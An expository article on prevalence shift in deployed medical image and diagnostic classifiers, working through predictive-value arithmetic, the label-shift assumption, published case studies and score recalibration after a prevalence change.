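# Prevalence shift in deployed medical image and diagnostic classifiers

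## What prevalence shift is and why it occurs

A diagnostic classifier is a program that takes a medical image, or a set of findings about a patient, and returns a score for how likely the patient is to have a particular disease. Its developers train, tune and validate it on cases with known diagnoses, called the development data. The cases it is later used on are called the deployment data. Prevalence is the share of examined patients or images that truly have the disease. A prevalence shift is a change in that share between development and deployment, while the appearance of diseased cases and of healthy cases stays the same. Machine-learning researchers also call this label shift, target shift or prior probability shift.

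Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, built a neural network that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia. They trained one version on images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% of which were labeled as showing pneumonia. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. They then tested the network on archived X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, where the prevalence was 1.2%, and from an Indiana University patient network, where the prevalence was 1.0% and every image came from an outpatient. Of the images the network flagged, 48% showed pneumonia at Mount Sinai, 1.4% at NIH and 1.1% at Indiana.

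### The measures, on 1,000 patients

The table below scales the network's results on held-out Mount Sinai images to 1,000 patients, counting one image per patient. The accuracy Zech and colleagues report implies that about 357 of every 1,000 test images had pneumonia, a slightly higher share than in the hospital's full dataset.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 339 | 365 | 704 |
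| Not flagged | 18 | 278 | 296 |
| Total | 357 | 643 | 1,000 |

A case is flagged when its score is above the decision threshold, which the team set low enough to catch 95% of pneumonias, as a screening programme might. That 95% (339 of 357) is the sensitivity, the share of diseased cases flagged. Specificity is the share of healthy cases not flagged, here 278 of 643, or 43%. Each of these measures uses a single column of the table, so the ratio of diseased to healthy cases does not affect it. The predictive values are calculated from the rows, which include both diseased and healthy cases. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged cases that have the disease, 339 of 704, or 48%, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of unflagged cases that do not, 278 of 296, or 94%. The flagged fraction is the share of all cases above the threshold, here 70%, and a clinic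 can count it without knowing any diagnoses.

Two further measures are calculated from the scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It was 0.802 at Mount Sinai. Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. In a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% probability of pneumonia have it.

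Now suppose a general practice adopts the network. *External validation of risk scores and multivariate models* reports pneumonia in 29 of 718 outpatients, or 4.0%, which is close to the rate in other primary-care studies. Of 1,000 such patients, 40 have pneumonia. If sensitivity and specificity carry over, the network flags 38 of these 40 and 545 of the 960 without pneumonia. The PPV drops from 48% to 6.5% and the NPV rises to 99.5%, although the network has not changed.

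The drop in PPV that Zech and colleagues measured was partly due to lower specificity. They reset the threshold at each site to keep sensitivity at 95% or just above, and specificity fell to 17.5% at NIH and 9.0% in Indiana. If specificity had stayed at 43%, PPV would still have fallen to about 2% at both sites, so prevalence accounts for most of the drop. But the AUROC was also lower at NIH (0.717), which a change in prevalence alone would not cause. The labels differed too, since the software that labelled the Mount Sinai reports counted an image as positive when the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility.

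### The label-shift assumption

Let Y stand for disease status (1 for diseased, 0 for healthy) and X for the image or findings. Write P for probabilities in the development data and Q for probabilities in deployment. Prevalence shift then means

P(Y) ≠ Q(Y), while P(X | Y) = Q(X | Y).

The equality on the right is the label-shift assumption. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018) state it in this form in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, and *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) gives the same pair of conditions for hospitals or regions with different incidence rates. The assumption is strong because P(X | Y = 1) covers all pneumonia images, from faint to unmistakable, so the mix of mild and severe cases has to stay the same, and so does the mix of healthy patients. Where the assumption holds, any fixed classifier keeps its sensitivity and specificity,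 as in the general practice example above, because disease status affects its output only through the image.

The argument for the assumption is that disease causes the findings on an image. In pneumonia, infection fills air spaces in the lung, and the filled spaces show up on the X-ray. This happens in the same way in each patient, regardless of how many others are ill. Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012), in *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, argue more generally that the mechanism that turns a cause into its effect contains no information about how often the cause occurs, so a change in the frequency gives no reason to expect a change in the mechanism. They call predicting the cause from the effect, as a diagnostic classifier does, anticausal prediction. The assumption is only a sensible default, since the event that makes a disease more common may also bring sicker patients.

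To tell whether the image causes the label or the label causes the image, Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest imagining that someone had digitally edited the image before it was labelled, and asking whether the label could then have been different. A laboratory's biopsy result for melanoma would not change, so the disease counts as the cause and the image as the effect. A dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by looking at the lesion, could well change, so the image causes the label and the argument for a fixed P(X | Y) no longer holds. Labels extracted from radiology reports, which Zech and colleagues used, are harder to classify, because the radiologist looks at the image but may also know the patient's blood tests. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, include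 this check in their procedure for adapting a classifier to a new prevalence.

Some papers get the definition the wrong way round. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, write that P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the image, is preserved under label shift. The preserved quantity is P(X | Y). Bayes' rule shows why P(Y | X) has to move. For an image x, the odds of disease in deployment are

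Q(Y = 1 | x) / Q(Y = 0 | x) = [P(x | Y = 1) / P(x | Y = 0)] × [Q(Y = 1) / Q(Y = 0)].

The first bracket measures how much more common the image is among diseased patients than among healthy ones, and it stays fixed under the label-shift assumption. The second bracket is the odds of disease before anyone looks at the image, and it changes with prevalence. An image ten times as common in patients with pneumonia as in those without it implies an 85% probability of pneumonia at the 35.7% prevalence of the Mount Sinai test images, but only 29% at the general practice's 4%. The probability is the same at every prevalence only if the image never occurs in one of the two groups. If P(X | Y) and P(Y | X) both stayed fixed, the prevalence would have to stay fixed too, provided the two groups share some images. The slip does little harm to the rest of the paper by Roschewitz and colleagues, who recommend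 recalibrating the outputs after a prevalence shift. A calibrated classifier would not need recalibrating if P(Y | X) were constant.

In covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but P(Y | X), the probability of disease given a particular image, stays the same. The usual examples are a new scanner or a different age mix. Castro and colleagues prefer separate names for a change in the patients (population shift) and a change in how the equipment records them (acquisition shift), because the usual vocabulary does not distinguish the two. Lipton and colleagues show why it matters to identify the kind of shift correctly, using a hypothetical classifier whose only input is whether the patient coughs. In ordinary times a cough is weak evidence of pneumonia, but during an epidemic the probability of pneumonia given a cough may rise substantially. An analyst who assumed covariate shift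 would notice more coughing patients but still assign each of them the old probability.

### Why prevalence changes

Many prevalence shifts begin with the way researchers assemble development data. Screening finds cancer in fewer than one in a hundred women, so researchers often enrich their mammogram sets with diseased cases. *Lessons learned from independent external validation of an AI tool* describes one set of 26,000 women representative of two British screening centres, 526 of whom (2.0%) received a breast cancer diagnosis within 39 months, and a second set of only positive cases, large enough for reliable statistics on each type of cancer. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, used equal numbers of women with cancer and healthy women to study how radiologists read. Chest X-ray collections vary just as widely.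 According to *Unsupervised Deep Anomaly Detection in Chest Radiographs*, 7,106 (24%) of the 29,684 usable images in a public pneumonia dataset from the Radiological Society of North America show lung opacity. Those images come from the same NIH collection in which Zech and colleagues reported a pneumonia prevalence of 1.2%, though labelling explains some of the gap, since an opacity suspicious for pneumonia is a broader category.

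Developers can also shift prevalence unintentionally, for instance by rebalancing diseased and healthy cases during training. Castro and colleagues point out that selection based on the diagnosis alone leaves P(X | Y) unchanged. Researchers use this to simulate prevalence shift by resampling a labelled dataset to the prevalence they want, as Godau and colleagues did for 30 public image-classification tasks. Simulated shifts therefore satisfy the label-shift assumption by construction, but a change in prevalence at a working clinic may not.

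Referral and screening pathways determine which patients reach the classifier. At Mount Sinai, pneumonia appeared on 41.1% of portable radiographs from inpatient wards and 32.8% of those from the emergency department. *Prediction model for pneumonia in primary care patients* reports a prevalence of 12% among patients whom general practitioners had judged to be at risk of pneumonia or another serious lung disorder, compared with 5% in GRACE, an earlier study of patients with acute cough. GRACE recruited in winter and the later study recruited all year round, so the doctors' selection evidently outweighed any effect of season.

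Prevalence varies with geography and season, as Godau and colleagues note, so it can change even when a classifier stays in one place. Lipton and colleagues describe a hypothetical pneumonia model trained in August on data with a prevalence of 0.1%. For months it predicts pneumonia in about 0.1% of patients, and then one week in January it does so in 5%. They suspect that the true rate would be even higher, because a model trained when the disease was rare tends to predict "no pneumonia" when the image is unclear. An epidemic also shifts prevalence, but on a larger scale and with less warning.

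Prevalence among examined patients can also change when the rules on who gets tested change, even if the number of sick people in the population stays constant. *Clinical factors, C-reactive protein point of care test and chest X-ray*, a survey of general practitioners, found that two-thirds expected an infiltrate (a shadow suggesting pneumonia) in more than 20% of the patients they sent for an X-ray. Primary-care studies have found pneumonia in only 5–13%. The paper suggests that doctors could rule out more cases beforehand with a blood test for C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation. If practices adopted that rule, many low-risk patients would not be X-rayed, and prevalence among the rest would rise. The remaining patients without pneumonia would mostly have raised inflammation, and their X-rays might not resemble those of the patients without pneumonia who were X-rayed before the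 change.

### Why the change is hard to see in use

Few clinics learn every diagnosis promptly enough to track prevalence by counting. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) describe diagnoses after deployment as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable". They also cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

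In breast screening, the delay lasts years. The British dataset needed 39 months of follow-up to capture almost all the cancers that the original mammogram might have revealed. A Danish study, *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population*, required follow-up until a cancer diagnosis or the next screening round, or for at least two years. The measured prevalence also depends on the length of follow-up. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a systematic review, reports a prevalence of 0.64–0.71% in studies that counted only cancers found at screening, and 0.71–1.22% in those that also counted interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. The studies covered different populations, so follow-up may not explain the whole difference.

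Confirmatory testing is also selective. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that radiologists in German screening centres recalled 41.9 of every 1,000 women for suspicious findings; 10.4 had a biopsy and 6.2 were diagnosed with breast cancer. The 958 women who were not recalled had no further assessment. The gap is smaller in pneumonia, but the outpatient study with 29 cases did not X-ray every participant either, and it accepted a doctor's clinical diagnosis in place of an abnormal image.

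Early diagnoses therefore come mainly from flagged patients. A clinic can calculate its PPV from these diagnoses, but a falling PPV may mean that the disease has become rarer or that specificity has worsened. The clinic learns of missed cases, such as the 18 in the table, only when the patients return with symptoms, and some may not return to the same clinic.

The flagged fraction is available immediately, but it can change little when prevalence changes. Between Mount Sinai and the imagined general practice, prevalence falls ninefold while the flagged fraction falls only from 70% to 58%, because so many of the flagged cases are false alarms. Roschewitz and colleagues note that a change in image characteristics can also alter the distribution of a classifier's outputs in much the same way as a change in prevalence.

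## Predictive values at a site with a different prevalence

A clinic that knows a classifier's sensitivity and specificity, and has a rough idea of how common the disease is among its own patients, can work out the predictive values before it flags a single case. Write Se for sensitivity, Sp for specificity and π for prevalence. Of all cases, a share Se·π is diseased and flagged, and a share (1 − Sp)(1 − π) is healthy and flagged. The PPV is the diseased share divided by the sum of the two, and the same reasoning applied to the unflagged cases gives the NPV:

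PPV = Se·π / [Se·π + (1 − Sp)(1 − π)]

NPV = Sp(1 − π) / [Sp(1 − π) + (1 − Se)π]

Both are Bayes' rule with "the classifier flags the case" (or does not) in place of the image. Dividing PPV by 1 − PPV gives a shorter form, in odds:

PPV / (1 − PPV) = [Se / (1 − Sp)] × [π / (1 − π)]

The first bracket, the positive likelihood ratio, is the same at every site under the label-shift assumption, so the odds that a flagged case is diseased are proportional to the odds of disease among everyone examined. Halving the prevalence roughly halves the PPV when false alarms far outnumber true ones, but barely changes it when the PPV is close to 100%. The odds that an unflagged case is diseased are [(1 − Se) / Sp] × [π / (1 − π)]. These odds approach zero as the disease gets rarer, so the NPV approaches 100%.

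The table gives calculated values for a sensitivity of 90%. The three specificities are close to those of the endoscopy classifier, the brain haemorrhage detector and the lung clot detector discussed below.

| Prevalence | PPV, specificity 73% | PPV, specificity 95% | PPV, specificity 99.8% | NPV, specificity 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 77% | 95% | 99.8% | 90.5% |
| 20% | 45% | 82% | 99% | 97.4% |
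| 10% | 27% | 67% | 98% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 3.3% | 15% | 82% | 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.8% | 31% | 99.99% |

At a PPV of 50%, false alarms are as frequent as true ones. This happens at a prevalence of about 5% with 95% specificity, and about 0.2% with 99.8% specificity. The high values in the NPV column are easy to achieve when a disease is rare. At 1% prevalence, a program that flagged nobody would have an NPV of 99%.

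### The RARE25 challenge

Barrett's oesophagus is a change in the lining of the lower oesophagus that follows long-standing acid reflux and raises the risk of cancer. Patients have regular endoscopies so that doctors can find neoplasia (here, early cancer or the abnormal tissue that precedes it) while they can still treat it through the endoscope. Well under 1% of patients progress to cancer each year. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of RARE25, a public competition to detect neoplasia in endoscopic images. Eleven teams submitted classifiers, and the organisers ran them on a hidden test set of 23,176 images without neoplasia and 3,232 with it.

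The main measure was the PPV at 90% sensitivity for neoplastic images. The organisers calculated it on the full test set and on 1,000 bootstrap samples. Each sample kept all the non-neoplastic images and drew neoplastic ones with replacement to give a ratio of 100 non-neoplastic images to 1 neoplastic image, which the organisers regard as realistic for surveillance. The winning entry, from the German Cancer Research Center, had an AUROC of 0.920 and a PPV of 0.320 on the full set, but its median PPV at 100:1 was 0.035. No team reached a PPV of 0.04 at that ratio.

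The change in prevalence is enough to explain the drop. The following steps are arithmetic on the published figures:

1. The full set contains 3,232 neoplastic images out of 26,408, a prevalence of 12.2%. At 90% sensitivity the classifier flags 2,909 of them.
2. If 2,909 images make up 32.0% of everything flagged, the classifier flags about 9,090 images in total, and 6,181 of these are false positives.
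3. The false-positive rate is 6,181 out of 23,176, or about 27%.
4. At 100:1 the same 23,176 healthy images accompany only 232 neoplastic ones. The classifier flags 209 of the 232 and the same 6,181 healthy images, so the PPV is 209 out of 6,390, or about 3.3%.

The reported median is 3.5%. Exact agreement would be surprising because the threshold that catches 90% of neoplastic images varies slightly between samples, but close agreement is expected because the shift was simulated. In a working endoscopy unit, the false-positive rate might be lower or higher than 27%.

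Jaspers and colleagues describe the hidden test set as sampled to reflect the low prevalence of routine surveillance. That description fits the 100:1 samples but not the full set, where neoplasia is about twelve times as common. A hospital that relied on the PPV from the full set would expect two false alarms for each true alarm, while the PPV from the 100:1 samples implies about 28.

The hospital would not have recognized the problem from AUROC or accuracy. The AUROC of 0.920 is the same at any prevalence if the label-shift assumption holds. Accuracy, the share of all images classified correctly, changes with prevalence, but in a misleading direction. A team from the University of York reported 97.25% accuracy on a held-out fifth of the public training images, about 5% of which showed neoplasia. Calling every image healthy would have been about 95% accurate. At 90% sensitivity, the York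 classifier's PPV on those images was 8.9%.

Prevalence can change which classifier ranks first. The area under the precision-recall curve averages the PPV over all levels of sensitivity. By this measure, the German team ranked first on the full set, but a team from the University of Tokyo ranked first at 100:1. Two classifiers can swap places when one has a lower false-positive rate at low sensitivity and the other has a lower rate at high sensitivity. At a single fixed sensitivity, the classifier with the lower false-positive rate has the higher PPV at every prevalence, so only sampling error can change their order.

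The winning team recalibrated its scores for the 100:1 ratio, but this kind of recalibration does not change the ranking of the images, so it cannot raise the PPV at a fixed sensitivity. That requires a lower false-positive rate. With sensitivity still at 90%, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 27% to 0.9% for half of the flagged images to be neoplastic at 100:1. These figures are all per image, and because an endoscopy can produce many images of one patient, the PPV per patient could be quite different.

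### Retinopathy screening in the clinic

An early field test shows a similar drop in real patients. *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence–Based Grading of Diabetic Retinopathy in Primary Care* (Kanagasingam, Xiao and colleagues, 2018) reports a six-month trial at a general practice in Western Australia of a classifier for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can end in blindness. Nurses photographed the eyes of 193 patients with diabetes, and both the classifier and an ophthalmologist read every image. The classifier flagged 17 patients for referral, but only two had retinopathy severe enough to need it, so the PPV was 12%. None of the other 176 patients had retinopathy that severe.

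Specificity was 92%, close to the 93% the same group had found when validating the system on a database of retinal images, so the classifier raised false alarms about as often as its developers had expected. But Kanagasingam and colleagues note that about one in three of the preselected images used in earlier validations of such systems showed disease, compared with 1% in their practice. At a prevalence of one in three, the field specificity and a sensitivity near 100% would have given a PPV of about 86%.

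The study had only two diseased patients, too few to estimate sensitivity. Its 95% interval for the PPV, 8–18%, is too narrow for a result of 2 out of 17. The Wilson method, a standard one for proportions, gives roughly 3–34%, and even the upper end is far below 86%.

*Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) examined a much larger deployment. Google's retinopathy classifier had screened more than 600,000 patients in Tamil Nadu, and American ophthalmologists graded a random sample of 4,537 patients from 45 sites. For severe or proliferative retinopathy, the stages most likely to cause loss of sight, prevalence was 3.7% and the PPV was 50.7%. For a broader category that adds swelling at the centre of the retina, prevalence was 10.1% and the PPV was 67.9%. The PPV was higher for the broader category, despite slightly lower specificity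 (94.9% against 96.4%), because the condition was nearly three times as common.

Brant and colleagues report only pooled figures for the 45 sites, which included village eye centres, diabetes clinics and large hospitals and probably differ in prevalence. The PPV should be lower than 50.7% at a diabetes clinic with few advanced cases and higher at a referral hospital. The sample also left out images on which the three graders could not agree, and these may well be the hardest for a classifier.

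PPV was lower in house-to-house screening. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* reports a PPV of 29.6% for referable retinopathy when a commercial Zeiss program graded images of 11,199 people across 20 regions of India. Field workers took the images with handheld cameras and without dilating the pupils, whereas the developers had trained the program on hospital images taken through dilated pupils. Sensitivity was only 63%, so prevalence may not be the only cause of the low PPV.

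### The same software in different hospitals

Several hospitals have published results for Aidoc, a commercial program that alerts radiologists to possible bleeding inside the skull on CT scans. In *Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage*, Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues (2026) ran it for three months on 2,153 consecutive emergency scans in Geneva, hiding its results from the radiologists. They compared its performance there with the results of five earlier studies, led by Kau, Seyam, Voter, Davis and Zia. They don't give the prevalence in those five studies, but it can be calculated from sensitivity, specificity and PPV. The last column of this table gives the prevalence calculated from the other three columns, and for Geneva it matches the 15.4% that the hospital counted.

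| Study | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zia | 82.1% | 97% | 64.8% | about 6% |
| Kau | 68.2% | 96.8% | 69.5% | about 10% |
| Voter | 92.3% | 97.7% | 81.3% | about 10% |
| Seyam | 87.2% | 93.9% | 70.5% | about 14% |
| Pedrini and colleagues | 84.0% | 94.4% | 73.2% | 15% |
| Davis | 73% | 94% | 73% | about 18% |

If the Geneva sensitivity and specificity applied everywhere, the PPV would range from 49% at the lowest of these prevalences to 77% at the highest. The measured PPVs follow prevalence only loosely. Voter's group found the highest PPV at one of the lower prevalences because its specificity of 97.7% produced fewer than half as many false positives per healthy patient as in Geneva. A hospital that uses a published PPV therefore assumes that its own prevalence and specificity match the study's.

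Prevalence also differs within a hospital. In Geneva, 20.1% of patients scanned for a suspected haemorrhage had one, as did 8.9% of those scanned for a suspected ischaemic stroke (a blocked artery). Calculated from the published counts, the PPV was about 79% in the haemorrhage group and 63% in the stroke group. Specificity was almost identical in the two groups. Sensitivity was higher in the stroke group (94.1% against 80.6%), which slightly narrowed the gap in PPV.

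The software's NPV in Geneva was 97.0%, although it missed 53 of the 331 haemorrhages, about one in six. The NPV was high despite these misses because 85% of the patients had no haemorrhage. To estimate what proportion of haemorrhages the software will miss, a radiologist needs its sensitivity.

A low PPV can also come from poor specificity. *Real-World Integration of an Automated Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* evaluated another commercial program, RAPID ICH, on consecutive emergency patients and found 203 false positives and 8 missed haemorrhages. Together with these counts, its sensitivity of 87.3% and specificity of 74% imply a prevalence of about 7.5% and a PPV of about 21%. An earlier study by Heit and colleagues had put specificity at 95.3%, which would have given a PPV of about 60% at the same prevalence. Most of the false alarms thus came from the loss of specificity,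 and a hospital that attributed them to its patient mix would not have corrected the main problem.

*Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection* states that its PPV may be inflated because 62.7% of the patients studied, at a referral centre, had a haemorrhage. *Automated detection of hyperdense artery sign on non-contrast CT* also projects predictive values at a lower prevalence. Its classifier for blocked large arteries in the brain had a PPV of 92.0% and an NPV of 65.3% in a selected group where 105 of 159 patients had a blockage. With the same sensitivity and specificity at a prevalence of 30%, the projected PPV is 71.5% and the projected NPV is 89.5%. In a second group of 226 consecutive patients with fewer blockages, sensitivity and specificity remained similar and the PPV fell. Any evaluation in a selected population could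 include such a projection, which is a simple calculation.

Very high specificity can keep the PPV high even when disease is rare. *Independent Evaluation of a Commercial AI Software for Incidental Findings* reviews studies of a program that looks for pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the arteries of the lung, on CT scans ordered for other reasons. Batra and colleagues measured a PPV of 86.8% at a prevalence of 1.3%, with a specificity of 99.8%. Langius-Wiffen and colleagues measured a PPV of 85.3% at a prevalence of 2.2%, with a specificity of 99.6%. At a prevalence of 1.3%, a program with the specificity of the Geneva haemorrhage software would have a PPV of about 16%. But a drop in specificity from 99.8% to 99.6% doubles the false alarms, and few validation studies are large enough to detect a drop that small.

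### What false alarms cost

Dividing 1 by the PPV gives the number of flagged patients a clinic has to follow up to find one with the disease. In the Australian practice, that number was between eight and nine. How much this matters depends on what the follow-up involves. Kanagasingam and colleagues suggest reducing the work by having an ophthalmologist review the flagged images before anyone refers the patient. At their practice, this would have meant reading images from 17 patients instead of booking 17 appointments, and the other 176 patients could have learned immediately that they needed no referral.

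During an endoscopy, the doctor has to respond to each alert immediately. Jaspers and colleagues expect frequent false alarms to lengthen procedures, add to the doctor's mental load and reduce trust in the system. A doctor who has dismissed 28 alerts in a row may dismiss the next one even if it is a neoplasia. This concern is reasonable, but the challenge tested classifiers on stored images, so it could not measure how doctors react.

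*Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, puts the PPV for brain haemorrhage in unselected emergency patients at 49.6–60.8% and considers the false alarms manageable. A radiologist reads every scan, so a false alert only moves a healthy patient's scan up the queue, and nobody is treated because of the alert alone. This looks a little optimistic given a study described in *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools*, in which the median reading time was 1 minute 14 seconds longer for scans that the software had wrongly flagged. The study concluded that the inefficiency might outweigh the benefit where volume is high and prevalence is low.

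False alerts may also affect the diagnosis. Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times* reports a comparison on 9,954 head scans, about a fifth of which showed haemorrhage. Radiologists' specificity was 99.8% without the software and 99.3% with it, or two and seven false diagnoses per 1,000 patients without haemorrhage. Reports on positive scans took 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 with it. Moving flagged scans up the queue is supposed to justify the false alerts, but it did not speed up reporting at that hospital, even at a fairly high prevalence.

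Screening programmes accept much lower PPVs. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in Uganda that offered chest X-rays to people in markets, at transit hubs and around health centres, and used the commercial program qXR to decide who should give sputum for a molecular tuberculosis test. Of 7,219 people with a valid test result, 382 (5.3%) were positive. This PPV would be poor in a hospital, but it is easier to accept here because the follow-up is a sputum sample and an undiagnosed patient can infect others.

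Sung and colleagues had to limit the number of tests per positive result, because laboratories can process only so many samples. They considered limits of 50 and 100 as the most tests a programme might be willing to run per positive result in any group of people. The average was 19, but the number varied widely with the score. About one in four people with scores of 0.9 or more tested positive. Among those with scores between 0.1 and 0.2, 17 of 2,166 did, which is about 127 tests for each case found.

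The World Health Organization's minimum target for a high-sensitivity tuberculosis screening test is 90% sensitivity and 60% specificity. In Uganda, where the estimated national prevalence is 0.3%, a program that just met this target would have a PPV of about 0.7% and need roughly 150 sputum tests for each case found. At a prevalence of 3%, it would need about 15. A health ministry therefore needs to know the prevalence, as well as the test's sensitivity and specificity, to judge whether it can afford the follow-up.

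Brant and colleagues defend their PPV of 50.7% by comparing it with the 3.7% prevalence. A flagged patient is 14 times as likely to have severe disease as a patient picked at random. This ratio is a fairer measure of how much a classifier contributes at low prevalence than the PPV alone. For the RARE25 winner at 100:1, the ratio is only about 3.5. The Indian programme also had good reason to tolerate false alarms, since about half of untreated eyes with severe proliferative retinopathy go blind within five years. It referred every patient in the sample with severe or proliferative disease, including four whom the classifier had graded as moderate.

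Even a small yield can justify some false alarms when a classifier searches for something doctors were not looking for. *Incidental pulmonary embolism detection on routine contrast-enhanced computed tomography* compares a four-month period before a hospital introduced embolism software with the same months a year later. The share of routine scans with a detected embolism rose from 0.35% to 0.63%, about 28 more patients per 10,000 scans. The software found only 65.6% of the emboli on the scans it analysed. A before-and-after comparison also cannot rule out that emboli were more common in the second year.

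## Predicted probabilities and decision thresholds after a prevalence change

The PPV describes flagged patients as a group. Many classifiers also give each patient a probability of disease, and a doctor may take a score of 0.80 to mean that four in five such patients have it. That interpretation is correct only at the prevalence for which the developers calibrated the classifier. The probabilities are too high at a lower prevalence and too low at a higher one. If the label-shift assumption holds and both prevalences are known, simple arithmetic can correct them.

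### The odds rule

Bayes' rule gives the odds of disease for an image x as a likelihood ratio multiplied by the odds of disease among everyone examined (the prevalence odds). The likelihood ratio stays fixed under the label-shift assumption, so dividing the equation for deployment by the one for development removes it:

Q(Y = 1 | x) / Q(Y = 0 | x) = [P(Y = 1 | x) / P(Y = 0 | x)] × [Q(Y = 1) / Q(Y = 0)] / [P(Y = 1) / P(Y = 0)]

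After a prevalence change, a patient's corrected odds of disease equal the odds implied by the classifier's score times the ratio of the new prevalence odds to the old. For example, if a classifier was calibrated on data in which half the patients were diseased and is then used in a clinic where the prevalence is 5%, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a corrected probability of about 0.17.

1. The old odds are 0.80 / 0.20 = 4.
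2. The prevalence odds have gone from 50/50 = 1 to 5/95 = 1/19.
3. The correct odds are 4 × 1/19 = 0.21, which is a probability of 0.17.

Counting patients gives the same answer. Of 1,000 development patients with a score of 0.80, 800 are diseased and 200 are healthy. In a deployment population as large as the development population, diseased patients are a tenth as common and healthy ones 1.9 times as common, so about 80 diseased and 380 healthy patients get this score. Of these 460 patients, 17% have the disease.

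Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, write the rule in this second form and call it well known. They multiply the probability of each class by the ratio of its new prevalence to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, proves an equivalent theorem. He points out that the correction needs only the ratio of an image's frequency among diseased patients to its frequency among healthy ones, which can be calculated from the old score and old prevalence. Nobody has to estimate the two frequencies themselves, which would be very hard for something as complex as an X-ray. A hospital can therefore correct the scores of a commercial program without retraining it or seeing its code.

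The table applies the rule to a classifier calibrated at 50% prevalence.

| Old score | Correct at 20% prevalence | Correct at 5% | Correct at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.003 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The correction multiplies every patient's odds by the same number, so it doesn't change how patients are ranked. The AUROC depends only on this ranking, so it is the same before and after the correction. A developer who checks only the AUROC will not notice that the probabilities are wrong. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes the AUROC as measuring an ideally calibrated version of the classifier instead of the scores it returns.

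The rule assumes that the old scores were calibrated. If the classifier is overconfident and only 65% of development patients with a score of 0.80 have the disease, the correct probability at 5% prevalence is 9%, about half of what the rule gives. The "old prevalence" must also be the one at which the scores are calibrated, which may differ from the prevalence in the training images. If developers train on equal numbers of diseased and healthy cases but then calibrate on a validation set with 10% diseased, the old prevalence is 10%.

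### Moving the decision threshold

In the example, a cut-off of 0.5 on the corrected probability corresponds to 0.95 on the old score, because corrected odds of 1 require old odds of 19. Silva Filho, Song and colleagues (2021) give the general formula in *Classifier Calibration*. If a classifier was trained with r diseased cases per healthy case and is used where there are r′, the cut-off on the old score moves from 0.5 to r / (r + r′). The cut-off falls when disease becomes more common. With four diseased patients for every healthy one, a classifier trained on balanced data should flag scores above 0.2.

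In practice, the decision threshold often stays the same after prevalence changes. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (2023) notes that imaging software often uses thresholds fixed in advance, ideally from large validation studies, assuming that the validation data remain representative of new patients.

Saerens and colleagues measured how much accuracy a classifier can lose when its scores are not corrected for a change in prevalence. They trained a small neural network on 500 artificial cases from each of two classes, then tested it on sets of 1,000 cases in which the first class made up 10% to 90%. They repeated the experiment ten times. When the first class made up 10% of cases, the uncorrected network classified 90.1% correctly, and correcting its scores with the true prevalence raised this to 94.0%. At 90%, the correction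 raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.0%. Between 40% and 60%, it made almost no difference. At both extremes, always choosing the more common class would have been right in 90% of cases, which is about as accurate as the uncorrected network at 10% and more accurate than it at 90%.

Accuracy weights a missed case and a false alarm equally, which few clinics would accept. The next table shows the consequences for a hypothetical classifier with an AUROC of 0.92, calibrated at 50% prevalence and used on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have the disease. The calculation assumes that the log-odds of the scores follow bell curves of equal width in the diseased and healthy groups.

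| Cut-off on the old score | Diseased, flagged | Diseased, missed | Healthy, flagged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 42 | 8 | 151 | 159 |
| 0.95 | 16 | 34 | 6 | 40 |

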